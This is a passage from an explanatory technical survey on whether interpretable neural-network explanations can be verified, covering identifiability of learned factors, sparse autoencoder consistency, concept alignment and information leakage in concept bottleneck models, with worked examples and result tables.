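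The size of the networks is a more serious difficulty. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, but they expect their method to extend to larger networks as verifiers keep improving quickly. The verifiers would have to improve a great deal, since the method took 50 minutes for a circuit of about 19 filters. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior, which would avoid the accumulation of errors but give up the certainty that distinguishes proof from sampling.

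Many proofs also cover only a small region of inputs. To make the search feasible, Paul and colleagues require a sufficient explanation to hold only for inputs within a distance ε of the original. Setting ε to its largest value, 1, removes this restriction, but network verifiers usually need a much smaller ε. The circuits of Hadad and colleagues have similar limits.

Some of the proofs don't have this restriction. The guarantee for the royal penguin applies to every picture whose activations satisfy the stated conditions, however different its pixels, and compact proofs for the small transformers cover every possible list. But the transformers' task has an exact definition, so a proof can compare the model's output with the right answer even on unlabelled lists. No such definition exists for bird species or good prose, so the crosscoder paper aims to bound the model's loss over its training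 dataset, and that bound would not cover new text.

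## Whether the true factors can be recovered

The proofs described so far take the predictor's variables as given, so we must separately establish whether training or extraction has recovered the true factors or a mixture of them.

Factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to order and scale. It doesn't matter whether size is the first variable or the third, or whether it is measured in centimetres or inches. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026), a study of health records, uses Judea Pearl's general definition, in which a quantity is identifiable if all models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of data agree on its value. Two such models that disagree are enough to show that the quantity is not identifiable.

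Both routes depend on whether the true factors can be recovered. A mixture of the factors may fit the training data as well as the factors themselves do, and several sets of directions in a trained network may meet an investigator's criterion equally well. The explanation then depends on which one the training or the search happens to find.

### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

Suppose every picture shows one circle. Let g₁ be its size and g₂ its horizontal position, each measured from the average in standard deviations. The two are independent and follow standard Gaussian distributions, or bell curves. A predictor marks a picture positive if the circle is larger than average, so its output depends only on the sign of g₁. Now rotate the two factors by 45 degrees:

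u₁ = (g₁ − g₂)/√2 and u₂ = (g₁ + g₂)/√2.

The probability of a pair of values depends only on g₁² + g₂², the squared distance from the average, and a rotation doesn't change distances. So the rotated values u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that receives them can rotate them back and produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. A developer therefore could not determine which pair of variables generated the pictures, however many unlabelled pictures they had.

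The explanations, however, differ. In the rotated variables, the predictor's rule becomes "positive if u₁ + u₂ is greater than 0", which weights both variables equally. A circle with size 1 and position −2 has the rotated values 2.12 and −0.71, so the explanation attributes the positive answer to u₁. If the circle moves to position 2, the values swap and the explanation attributes the answer to u₂, although the size is the same. Each rotated variable alone predicts the output correctly for 75% of pictures, whereas the true position does no better than chance. A developer who labelled these variables "size" and "position" would wrongly conclude that the predictor uses position.

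### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem isn't specific to Gaussians. Their theorem concerns two or more continuous factors z that are statistically independent, so that p(z) is the product of the separate densities p(zᵢ). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while

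∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.

Changing any one of the true factors changes all of the new variables. For factors that aren't Gaussian, we can construct such a function by converting each factor to its percentile and then to the standard Gaussian value at that percentile, rotating the resulting vector, and reversing both conversions.

A method that uses only the inputs can't distinguish a model built on z from one built on f(z). A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), and vice versa. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help. The theorem assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also places no restriction on how the factors generate the inputs. Real pictures may have structure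 that favours the true factors, so the theorem does not rule out success on a particular dataset, but that success has to come from assumptions about both the method and the data.

To test existing methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets with known factors. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, including the beta-VAE, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points per strength. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

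A developer without labels also had no reliable way to pick out the good runs, because reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not consistently track disentanglement. A method and penalty chosen by their score on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials when judged by a different score on another dataset. For verification, the difficulty of picking out good runs matters more than the average score, because an auditor has to judge one particular model.

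### Additional information that rules out the rotation

Labels are the most direct remedy. In the circle example, u₁ has a correlation of only 0.71 with size, so a modest number of pictures with known sizes would be enough to show that it is the wrong variable. Pairs of pictures that differ in only one factor also help. If the circle grows by one standard deviation and stays in place, both rotated variables change by 0.71, which violates the requirement that only one variable change.

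Another remedy is an auxiliary variable, an extra observation about each input, such as the time of recording or a class label. The factors must be independent among inputs that share a value of this variable. Suppose the circles come from two sources. Position has a variance of 1 in both, while size has a variance of 1 in the first and 9 in the second. Size and position are uncorrelated within each source, but u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of 0.8 in the second. Requiring independence within each source therefore excludes the 45-degree mixture.

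*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) turned this idea into a general training method. A network learns to distinguish real pairs of an input and its auxiliary value from pairs with a randomised auxiliary value. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) applies the same approach to VAEs by letting the prior depend on the auxiliary variable. GlanceNets use this kind of prior, with the class as the auxiliary variable.

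The guarantees vary in strength. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes an earlier guarantee that the factors can be recovered, but only up to a linear transformation. The 45-degree rotation is a linear transformation, so this guarantee would not prevent the misleading explanation of the circle predictor.

A developer can also restrict how the factors generate the input, for example by assuming that each factor affects different pixels. This requires no labels, groups or pairs, so it suits the post-hoc route, where an investigator may have little more than a trained network and some images.

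### Conditions for recovering concepts after training

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out when an investigator can recover the true factors from a finished encoder without labels. Let e be the encoder's output for a picture and z the picture's true factors. They assume that

e = Dz,

where D is an unknown invertible matrix. The encoder may mix the factors, but only by adding them together with fixed weights. The investigator looks for a matrix M such that Me equals z up to order and scale. Each row of M is a concept direction.

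| Method | Condition on the factors | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The encoder represents them as perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, with at most one Gaussian | None beyond linear encoding |
| Disjoint mechanisms | None | Each factor affects separate pixels, and the encoder ignores irrelevant changes |
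| Independent mechanisms | None | The factors' effects on the pixels are perpendicular and vary in relative strength, and the encoder ignores irrelevant changes |

PCA looks for perpendicular directions whose values are uncorrelated, and ICA looks for directions whose values are independent. In the circle example, u₁ and u₂ are just as independent as size and position, which is why ICA allows at most one Gaussian factor.

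The other two criteria allow correlated factors. They use the encoder's gradients, which measure how strongly each variable responds to a small change in each pixel. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the true variables respond with strengths (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating the variables by 45 degrees mixes them, and the responses become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The disjoint criterion multiplies the absolute values of the two variables' responses at each pixel and sums the products. The sum is 0 for the true variables and 1 for the mixture, so the criterion rules out the mixture.

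The independent criterion keeps the signs, so the mixture gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the criterion doesn't distinguish the two pairs. The relative strengths therefore have to vary between pictures. If the true responses to a second picture are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the same rotation gives (1.41, −0.71) and (1.41, 0.71). The sum is now 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the mixture fails the criterion. Leemann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sky divided into "left sky" and "right sky". If both parts always affect the pixels with the same strength, a division into upper and lower sky would be just as good.

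Applying either criterion means adjusting M by gradient descent until these sums are as close to zero as possible on real pictures. Tests on two artificial datasets, whose encoders satisfied the assumptions exactly, confirmed the theory. In the first dataset, which had four bars in separate places, only the disjoint criterion recovered the factors perfectly. In the second, which had a single bar that changed in colour, width and position, only the independent criterion succeeded.

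Ordinary pictures fit these conditions less well. The shape and colour of an object affect many of the same pixels, so their effects aren't disjoint. Encoders may also represent factors nonlinearly, in which case no matrix M can recover them exactly. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases don't strictly meet their requirements and the results depend on how far a case departs from them.

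### Experiments with correlated factors

To measure recovery, Leemann and colleagues used the DCI score, named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. An evaluator trains a model to predict each true factor from the learned variables, then measures how much each variable contributes to each prediction. If pᵢₖ is the share of variable i's importance that goes to factor k, and there are K factors, the disentanglement part of the score is

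Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ pᵢₖ log_K pᵢₖ.

A variable that helps predict only one factor scores 1, and one that is equally important for all of them scores 0. Intermediate scores are not intuitive. With six factors, a variable that is twice as important for one factor as for another, and unimportant for the rest, still scores 0.645.

The researchers used Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered objects with six factors. They resampled it so that two factors were correlated, trained four kinds of VAE, and applied the extraction methods to each learned representation. The table shows the scores for all four VAEs when the floor and background colours were correlated, and for one other case.

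| VAE and correlated factors | As trained | PCA | ICA | Independent mechanisms | Disjoint mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE, floor and background colour | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| FactorVAE, floor and background colour | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| beta-TCVAE, floor and background colour | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| DIP-VAE, floor and background colour | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |
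| FactorVAE, orientation and size | 0.712 | 0.556 | 0.340 | 0.595 | 0.556 |

Disjoint mechanisms gave the best score in 11 of the 12 combinations of VAE and correlated pair. The beta-VAE's score rose from 0.497 to 0.641, so extraction can improve a representation already trained for disentanglement. A developer can therefore combine the two routes by training for disentanglement, searching the result for better directions, and building the explanation on those.

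The exception is the FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size, which fell from 0.712 to 0.556. Shapes3D only roughly meets the conditions for disjoint mechanisms, so the search can also move a good representation away from the true factors. A developer who doesn't know those factors would have no direct way to tell whether extraction had improved or damaged the representation.

In a further test, Leemann and colleagues gave the factors Gaussian distributions and gradually increased the correlation between floor and background colour. The extraction methods kept an average lead of 0.145 over the beta-VAE up to a correlation of 0.85, beyond which the lead disappeared. The researchers suggest that the beta-VAE may by then have merged the two colours into one variable. If so, no choice of directions could separate them.

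The results were different for an ordinary classifier, whose training did not encourage disentanglement. It sorted Shapes3D pictures into eight classes and had six internal variables. The researchers again varied the correlation between floor and background colour.

| Correlation | As trained | PCA | ICA | Independent mechanisms | Disjoint mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.652 | 0.266 | 0.369 |
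| Weakest tested | 0.247 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.392 |
| Intermediate | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.309 | 0.302 | 0.411 |
| Strongest tested | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.435 |

When the factors were uncorrelated, ICA scored far higher than disjoint mechanisms, at 0.652 against 0.369. Training a classifier pushes the pictures into clusters, which are far from Gaussian and so suit ICA. When the factors were correlated, disjoint mechanisms scored highest, but sometimes by very little. At the weakest correlation, the lead over PCA was 0.019, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03. An investigator therefore has to know roughly how the factors are related before choosing a method, but those relationships are part of what the method is supposed to discover.

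Leemann and colleagues also extracted 30 concepts from a network that classifies bird species. One concept ordered the photographs from black birds to white birds, and its values correlated with people's annotations of the birds' primary colour. Nobody knows the full set of factors behind these photographs, so the researchers could not calculate a DCI score.

The scores from different datasets are not directly comparable. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested such measures on artificial encoders with known properties and found that correlation between the true factors can lower the DCI score of a mixed representation even when the encoder stays the same. Comparisons within one row of the tables are safer, because every method in a row started from the same representation.

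### Directions that matter to the predictor

PCA, ICA and the two mechanism criteria do not use the predictor's output, which can help to choose between directions. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, add a layer that rotates a network's activations and then rotates them back. Any rotation leaves every prediction unchanged, so they select the one that concentrates relevance, an estimate of how much each group of directions contributed to the output. For an image classifier's "basketball" score, the method separated the contributions of the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

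The simplest version of the method looks for the direction u with the greatest average value of

(u · a)(u · c),

where a contains the activations and c measures how strongly the output responds to each of them. In the circle example, suppose a network holds u₁ and u₂ and computes the score (u₁ + u₂)/√2. Its response c is then (0.71, 0.71) for every picture. The activations of the positive pictures also average out along that direction, so the method selects (0.71, 0.71), which is size. The predictor's output has supplied the information that the pictures alone could not.

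This works because the predictor depends on size alone. If it relied on the sum of size and position, the same search would return that sum. So relevance can recover a variable the predictor uses, but that variable need not be a factor that generated the pictures.

### Sparse autoencoders

Identifiability is also a problem for the features of sparse autoencoders. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls features statistically identifiable if training yields consistent results, and structurally identifiable if those results are also correct. Correctness requires additional assumptions about how the data arose. Consistency is easier to test, because an investigator can train the autoencoder twice and compare the features.

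Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, made that comparison. They distinguish the dictionary, which is the list of feature directions, from the codes, which are the strengths of the features for each input. They proved that even a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For example, suppose a dictionary contains "red" in the direction (1, 0), "triangle" in the direction (0, 1) and "red triangle" in the direction (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder may use two features at a time. It can write the activations (2, 1) as

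- 2 × red + 1 × triangle, or
- 1 × red + 1.41 × red triangle.

Both are exact, but one explanation includes the concept "triangle" on its own and the other doesn't.

To rule out such coincidences, Nelson and colleagues adapt a condition from signal processing called the restricted isometry property. With D for the dictionary and z for a code with few non-zero values, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

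The condition requires a combination of features to have roughly the same length as its code, so two different codes can't produce the same activations. The difference between the two codes above is 1 for red, 1 for triangle and −1.41 for red triangle. Its squared length is 4, but the corresponding features sum to zero, which violates the condition for any δ below 1.

Checking every combination is infeasible, because 4,096 features with 40 in use at a time give about 10⁹⁶ combinations. Nelson and colleagues require the property only for combinations that arise from pairs of codes in the data, a condition that an investigator can estimate on a trained autoencoder. They prove that the dictionary and codes are nearly identifiable if reconstruction is accurate enough and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In particular, no two features may always occur together. Red and triangle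 would fail this requirement in the original training set of coloured shapes, where every triangle is red.

They then trained several versions of the autoencoder on artificial data, on the small language model Pythia-160M and on the image model DINOv2. The standard version keeps only the 40 strongest features. The modified versions successively add features with negative strengths, a penalty for violating the restricted isometry property, and an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. The table shows how similar the feature directions were between runs and how much the active features overlapped, measured as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

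| Version | Similarity of directions, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia | Overlap, DINOv2 | Overlap, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.113 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.487 |
| Penalty added | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.487 |
| Multistep encoder added | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.997 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two standard autoencoders, trained on the same activations, agree on about 23 of the 40 features active for a typical input. Allowing negative strengths raises this to about 31. The complete method was almost perfectly consistent on the artificial data. On both real models it reconstructed the activations best but was less consistent than the standard method. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower consistency to difficulties in optimisation. On Pythia, the penalty improved the measured isometry, but the overlap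 fell from 0.631 to 0.526, so improving this testable condition did not ensure more consistent features.

Theorems about recovering the true features need stronger assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a large enough autoencoder recovers them fully and uniquely when they are extremely sparse, meaning that almost no input contains more than one. If colour and shape were separate features, a red triangle would break this condition. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input and does not require their number to be known in advance. Its theorem assumes, among other conditions, that the features are almost perpendicular, and it identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data.

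### Causal representation learning on a real system

Causal representation learning tries to recover both the factors behind the data and the causal relations between them. Researchers have proved many identifiability theorems for it, but they usually test the methods on artificial data that satisfy the theorems' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a physical experiment instead. Light from a coloured source passes through two rotating polarising filters to a camera. The researchers set the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters, so they knew all five factors exactly. They tested three methods that rely on different kinds of additional information.

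- Contrastive learning uses data from experiments that each shift one factor. Its recovery score was 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator and 0.285 on the real images. On the real images, five training runs also produced very different causal graphs. The theory allows for some noise, but the implementation assumes that the factors determine the image exactly.
- Multiview learning compares different measurements of the same event to find the factors they share. It recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even though it also received sensor readings that were almost perfectly correlated with those angles.
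- CITRIS uses sequences in which it knows which factor changed at each step. It failed on both the real and the simulated images.

Because two of the methods did about as badly on the simulated images, unrealistic assumptions can't be the whole explanation. Gamella and colleagues also suspect problems in training. An identifiability theorem typically describes the best possible solution given infinite data, and a training run may not find that solution.

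The recovery score in the contrastive test was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each factor with one variable and averages the correlations of these pairs. Another common measure, R², is the share of a factor's variation that an evaluator can predict from all the variables together. For the rotated circle variables, R² is 1 but the MCC is 0.71. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of realistic simulations, reports a similar gap when methods run on data that don't satisfy their assumptions. On its image scenes, one method averaged an R² of 0.973 and an MCC of 0.432. The method's variables contained nearly all the information about the factors but did not separate them.

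That method was designed to recover groups of factors rather than single factors. Recovering groups can be enough for some claims. Marconato and colleagues define a weaker form of disentanglement in which one group of variables holds the content relevant to the task and is unaffected by changes in style. An auditor could verify that the output does not depend on style, but could not say which part of the content mattered.

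The MCC can be misleading too. Suppose one variable is 0.8 × size + 0.6 × position and another is 0.6 × size + 0.8 × position. If size and position are uncorrelated, the MCC is 0.80. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.98, although the mixture is the same. Joshi and colleagues prove that this happens more generally, and that a high score can also arise by chance when there are many variables and few samples. With half as many variables as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. They recommend reporting the score of a random encoder for comparison.

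### Which assumptions data can test

Some of the assumptions behind these theorems concern the trained model, and investigators can check them on any real dataset. Assumptions about the true factors, or about the process that turned those factors into data, are harder to check.

| Assumption | How someone could test it |
|---|---|
| Features that occur together are distinct enough | Measure the restricted isometry property on the trained autoencoder |
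| Training gives consistent features | Train again from other random starting points and compare |
| The encoder represents the factors linearly | Fit a linear model to inputs with labelled factors |
| The factors are independent, overall or within groups | Measure their correlations on inputs with labelled factors |
| Each factor affects separate pixels | Change one factor at a time and compare the pictures |
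| The factors determine the input without noise | Repeat the measurement with the factors held fixed |

The last four tests require labels or control over the factors. Even the light experiment could test only the assumptions about how the five settings turn into images and sensor readings, because the researchers chose the causal relations between the settings.

Without labels or control, data can sometimes refute an assumption but not confirm it. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* explains that data can contradict an assumption that implies something observable, but if they agree with it, another model in which the assumption is false may fit them equally well. For example, if ICA can't find any independent directions in an encoder's output, either the factors are dependent or the encoding isn't linear. If ICA does find independent directions, they may still be the wrong ones, as u₁ and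 u₂ would be in the circle example.

Labels remove much of this uncertainty where people can provide them. In the light experiment, Gamella and colleagues also trained a simple network on images labelled with the five settings. It reliably recovered all five from new images, including the filter angles that the multiview method had missed.

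## Whether a named concept means what its name says

In the light experiment, the researchers could check every recovered variable against a setting they had chosen. But a variable that recovers a factor can still mislead a reader. Someone who sees "size: 4" in an explanation will assume that 4 means larger than 3 and that the number reflects size alone, but disentanglement guarantees only that no other factor affects the number.

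### Scrambled and merged values

Suppose circles come in five sizes, numbered 1 to 5, and an encoder represents those sizes with a variable that takes the values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 respectively. Changing a circle's colour or position without changing its size does not affect the variable, so the variable passes the test for disentanglement. But when the variable rises from 2 to 3, the circle shrinks from size 4 to size 1. If the top layer gives this variable a positive weight, a reader will wrongly conclude that larger circles score higher.

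An encoder can also merge values. If size is measured in standard deviations from the average, and a variable is the square of the circle's size, then sizes of −2 and 2 both give 4. The variable still depends on size alone, but it doesn't distinguish a very small circle from a very large one.

Marconato and colleagues describe naming as a game. A person has a knob for each factor and a display of the model's variables. They turn one knob, see which variable changes, and give that variable the knob's name. This works only if the variable responds to only one knob, in a way the person can anticipate.

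### The two conditions for concept alignment

Marconato and colleagues turn this game into a definition of concept alignment. Each variable Mⱼ that people are supposed to understand must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G, N),

where G is a single factor that people understand, N is independent noise and μⱼ is some function. This form has to satisfy two conditions:

- **No mixing.** As long as G stays fixed, forcing the other factors to change does not affect Mⱼ.
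- **Monotonic relation.** As G increases, the average of Mⱼ over the noise either always rises or always falls.

They prove that the no-mixing condition is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment is the stronger property because it also requires the monotonic condition, which is the only condition that the scrambled and squared variables fail.

The definition allows several variables to represent the same factor, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. It also allows a group of variables to represent a factor together. A model may use one variable per shape, because shapes have no natural order, or describe a position by rotated coordinates, because people can still follow how the coordinates change. Marconato and colleagues doubt that people could follow a group that mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky. They have no formula for which mixtures people can follow,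 and suggest user studies.

An aligned variable can still be inaccurate, because the monotonic condition concerns averages. Suppose a variable averages 1.0 for small circles and 1.1 for large ones, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The variable is aligned with size, but a random large circle has a higher value than a random small one only about 53% of the time.

Alignment also depends on who reads the explanation. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. A familiar word in an existing dataset's labels may also mean something different to a particular reader. Marconato and colleagues therefore apply the two conditions to the relation between a person's own concepts and the model's variables.

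They argue that the same conditions apply to extracted concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, these are the variables that feed the top layer. On the post-hoc route, they are the concepts the explainer produces. An extracted "red" that meets both conditions is correctly named even if the predictor ignores colour, because whether the predictor uses the concept is a separate question.

### The dSprites test

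Even when concept labels are correct, a variable can contain information beyond the concept it is named for, which is called leakage. The earlier example used dSprites, a dataset of small white figures on a black background, and its variables for shape and size also contained information about the figures' position.

In every training picture, the figure is in the centre. The researchers then freeze the encoder and give it pictures with figures near the top-right or bottom-left corner. Using only the encoder's variables for shape and size, a new classifier predicts which of the two corners is closer with better-than-chance accuracy.

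Marconato and colleagues explain that the encoder separates the factors only for the kinds of picture it was trained on. Its training pictures had no figures near the edge, so the variables for shape and size may change with position there. A GlanceNet trained on centred figures should reject a picture with a figure in the corner as unlike its training data. Rejecting the picture keeps leaked information from affecting the output, but does not remove it from the variables.

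Leakage can also occur on familiar pictures, which a rejection step would accept. Suppose a model must classify cats and dogs using only the concepts "tail" and "fur". Both animals have both, so the concepts should not separate them. But a model that stores "fur" as a number between 0 and 1 could give cats 0.98 and dogs 0.94, and so tell them apart. Havasi and colleagues blame this leakage on using continuous values for yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues reply that the cause is mixing, because a variable that depended on fur alone could not distinguish the animals, continuous or not. The two explanations are compatible, since continuous values can carry extra information and mixing adds it.

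### Measuring leakage

Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the concept variables improve predictions of a label they should not help with. With M for those variables and Y for the label, leakage is

Λ = max E[ln q(Y | M)] − max E[ln r(Y)],

where E is the average over the test data. The first maximum is over all classifiers q that see the concept variables, and the second is over all classifiers r that see nothing. In the dSprites test, suppose both corners are equally common. A classifier that sees nothing can do no better than give each corner a probability of 0.5, for an average of ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the concept variables let a classifier pick the right corner 80% of the time, with a stated confidence of 0.8, its average is −0.50. Leakage is then 0.19.

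They also prove limits for this quantity. Mutual information, I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and equals zero if the two are independent. With G′ for the factors that the concept variables should ignore,

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G′; Y).

Leakage therefore cannot exceed the information the ignored factors contain about the label. If the concept variables contain no information about those factors, leakage is zero.

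The converse, that zero leakage means the variables contain no such information, does not hold for a single label, although Marconato and colleagues also claim it. Suppose figures are spread evenly over the picture and the "size" variable records their position along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The variable then contains information about position, but Λ is zero because this information does not help predict whether the top-right or bottom-left corner is closer. An auditor would have to repeat the test with other labels.

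Other measures compare each variable with the true value of its concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage. With Cᵢ for the true concept, Ĉᵢ for the model's variable and Y now for the predictor's own target, they are

- inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)
- task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the "red" variable carries more information about "triangle" than true redness does. Researchers usually have to estimate these amounts of information, because the variables are continuous and may consist of many numbers.

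These comparisons would miss the fault in the coloured shapes example. In the training set, knowing whether a shape is red is enough to know whether it is a triangle, so no variable can carry more information about "triangle" than the true "red" label does, even if the variable called "red" responds only to triangles.

### Why a concept bottleneck need not restrict information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each variable for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a single variable could encode the entire image and still meet the objective.

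For example, a model might use a sigmoid function to turn its variable for "red" into a probability. Values of 2 and 5 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.99, so both count as red. But the top layer receives the original values, and the difference between 2 and 5 can carry information about shape or position.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, also tries to predict each variable from the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With f(x) for the variable's average value on picture x and g(c) for the target, training adds a penalty proportional to

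½ (f(x) − g(c))².

A red picture with a value of 2 has a penalty of 0.5, and one with a value of 5 has a penalty of 2. The penalty pushes both values towards 3, which removes the difference between them. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each variable, so small remaining differences are hard to use.

To test this, the researchers withheld some known properties from the concept list and measured how much the variables revealed about them. With N for a withheld property, C for the true concepts, Z for the variables and H for uncertainty, the measure is

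[H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N).

It is 0% if the variables add no information beyond the true concepts. The table shows the average for task-relevant withheld properties, along with the accuracy of the final output.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, low penalty | Leakage, high penalty | Accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Accuracy, low penalty | Accuracy, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
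| MPI3D (objects with known factors) | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB (bird species) | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (kinds of animal) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the ordinary bottleneck scored 99.9%, while models that based their output only on true-or-false concept predictions scored about 24%. Most of the ordinary bottleneck's success therefore came from information that its concept names do not describe. An explanation listing each concept's value and weight would be misleading, because it would show the calculation correctly but not the reason for the answer.

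The penalty almost completely removed leakage on the two synthetic datasets but had little effect on CIFAR-10. It barely affected concept accuracy, which on CUB, for example, fell from 96.3% to 95.8% at the highest penalty.

Concept names can be inaccurate even when the leakage score is low. On Shapes3D, the low penalty reduced measured leakage to 2.5%, but accuracy remained at 100%, far above the about 30% that the concepts support. The score covers only the properties the researchers withheld, so the variables can still carry other information about the answer.

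Developers also must choose the penalty's strength without knowing which properties are missing from their concept list. Almudévar and colleagues looked for a substitute measure that uses only the known concepts. Disentanglement scores were unreliable, because the strength of their rank correlation with leakage ranged from 0.43 to 0.99 across the datasets. A score that measures whether variables are more strongly related to each other than their concepts are did better, at 0.66 to 0.90.

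### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argued in June 2026 that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. A concept list is complete if the input adds almost no information about the output once the concepts are known (I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0). He considers incomplete lists normal, because labels are expensive and nobody can anticipate every concept a task will need. A model that recognises reptiles without the concept "scales" must either get that information some other way or make more mistakes.

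He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part that changes when someone corrects the concept, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. With R for all the remainders together, the conditions are

- sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. Sufficiency means that the remainders contain whatever the concept list lacks. Localisation means that what a concept contributes to the answer is in the part that a correction changes.

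To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the error of the model's final output when every concept prediction is replaced with its true value. He proves that minimising this term achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions. He only hypothesises that it should also produce localisation, because neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions, and relying on the corrected value is simpler than storing the same information elsewhere.

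He tested this on the CUB bird pictures with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. He compared a model that had 500 additional unnamed variables with a strict bottleneck that had none.

| | Strict bottleneck | 500 additional variables, with the new term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept score | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Shared top-five weights | 4.45 of 5 | 4.31 of 5 |

The concept score is the probability that a picture with the concept gets a higher value than a picture without it. The last row compares the five largest weights for each species with those of a strict bottleneck. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different starting points share 4.45 of the five on average, so by this measure the leaky model uses the concepts in almost the same way as a strict one. Without the new term, the overlap was only 2.01. Correcting concepts also improved the leaky model's accuracy.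 Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone would call the strict model interpretable but not the leaky one.

One answer is that the top-five comparison ignores the other variables' combined contribution, and 500 small weights can outweigh five large ones. The unnamed variables probably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. They also make the predictor harder to verify. In a strict bottleneck with 22 yes-or-no concepts, an auditor can in principle check all 2²² (about four million) combinations and know every answer the top layer can give. With the additional variables, the same combination of concepts can lead to different answers. The auditor would need a limit on the unnamed variables' total contribution, like the one Soria and colleagues calculated for unlisted prototypes.

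Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections when the concept list is incomplete, and that the named concepts then only partially explain the models' outputs. He also accepts that leakage may make models less reliable on new kinds of input or help them exploit accidental cues. He considers these concerns legitimate and does not try to disprove them, but regards exploiting accidental cues as a problem for neural networks in general.

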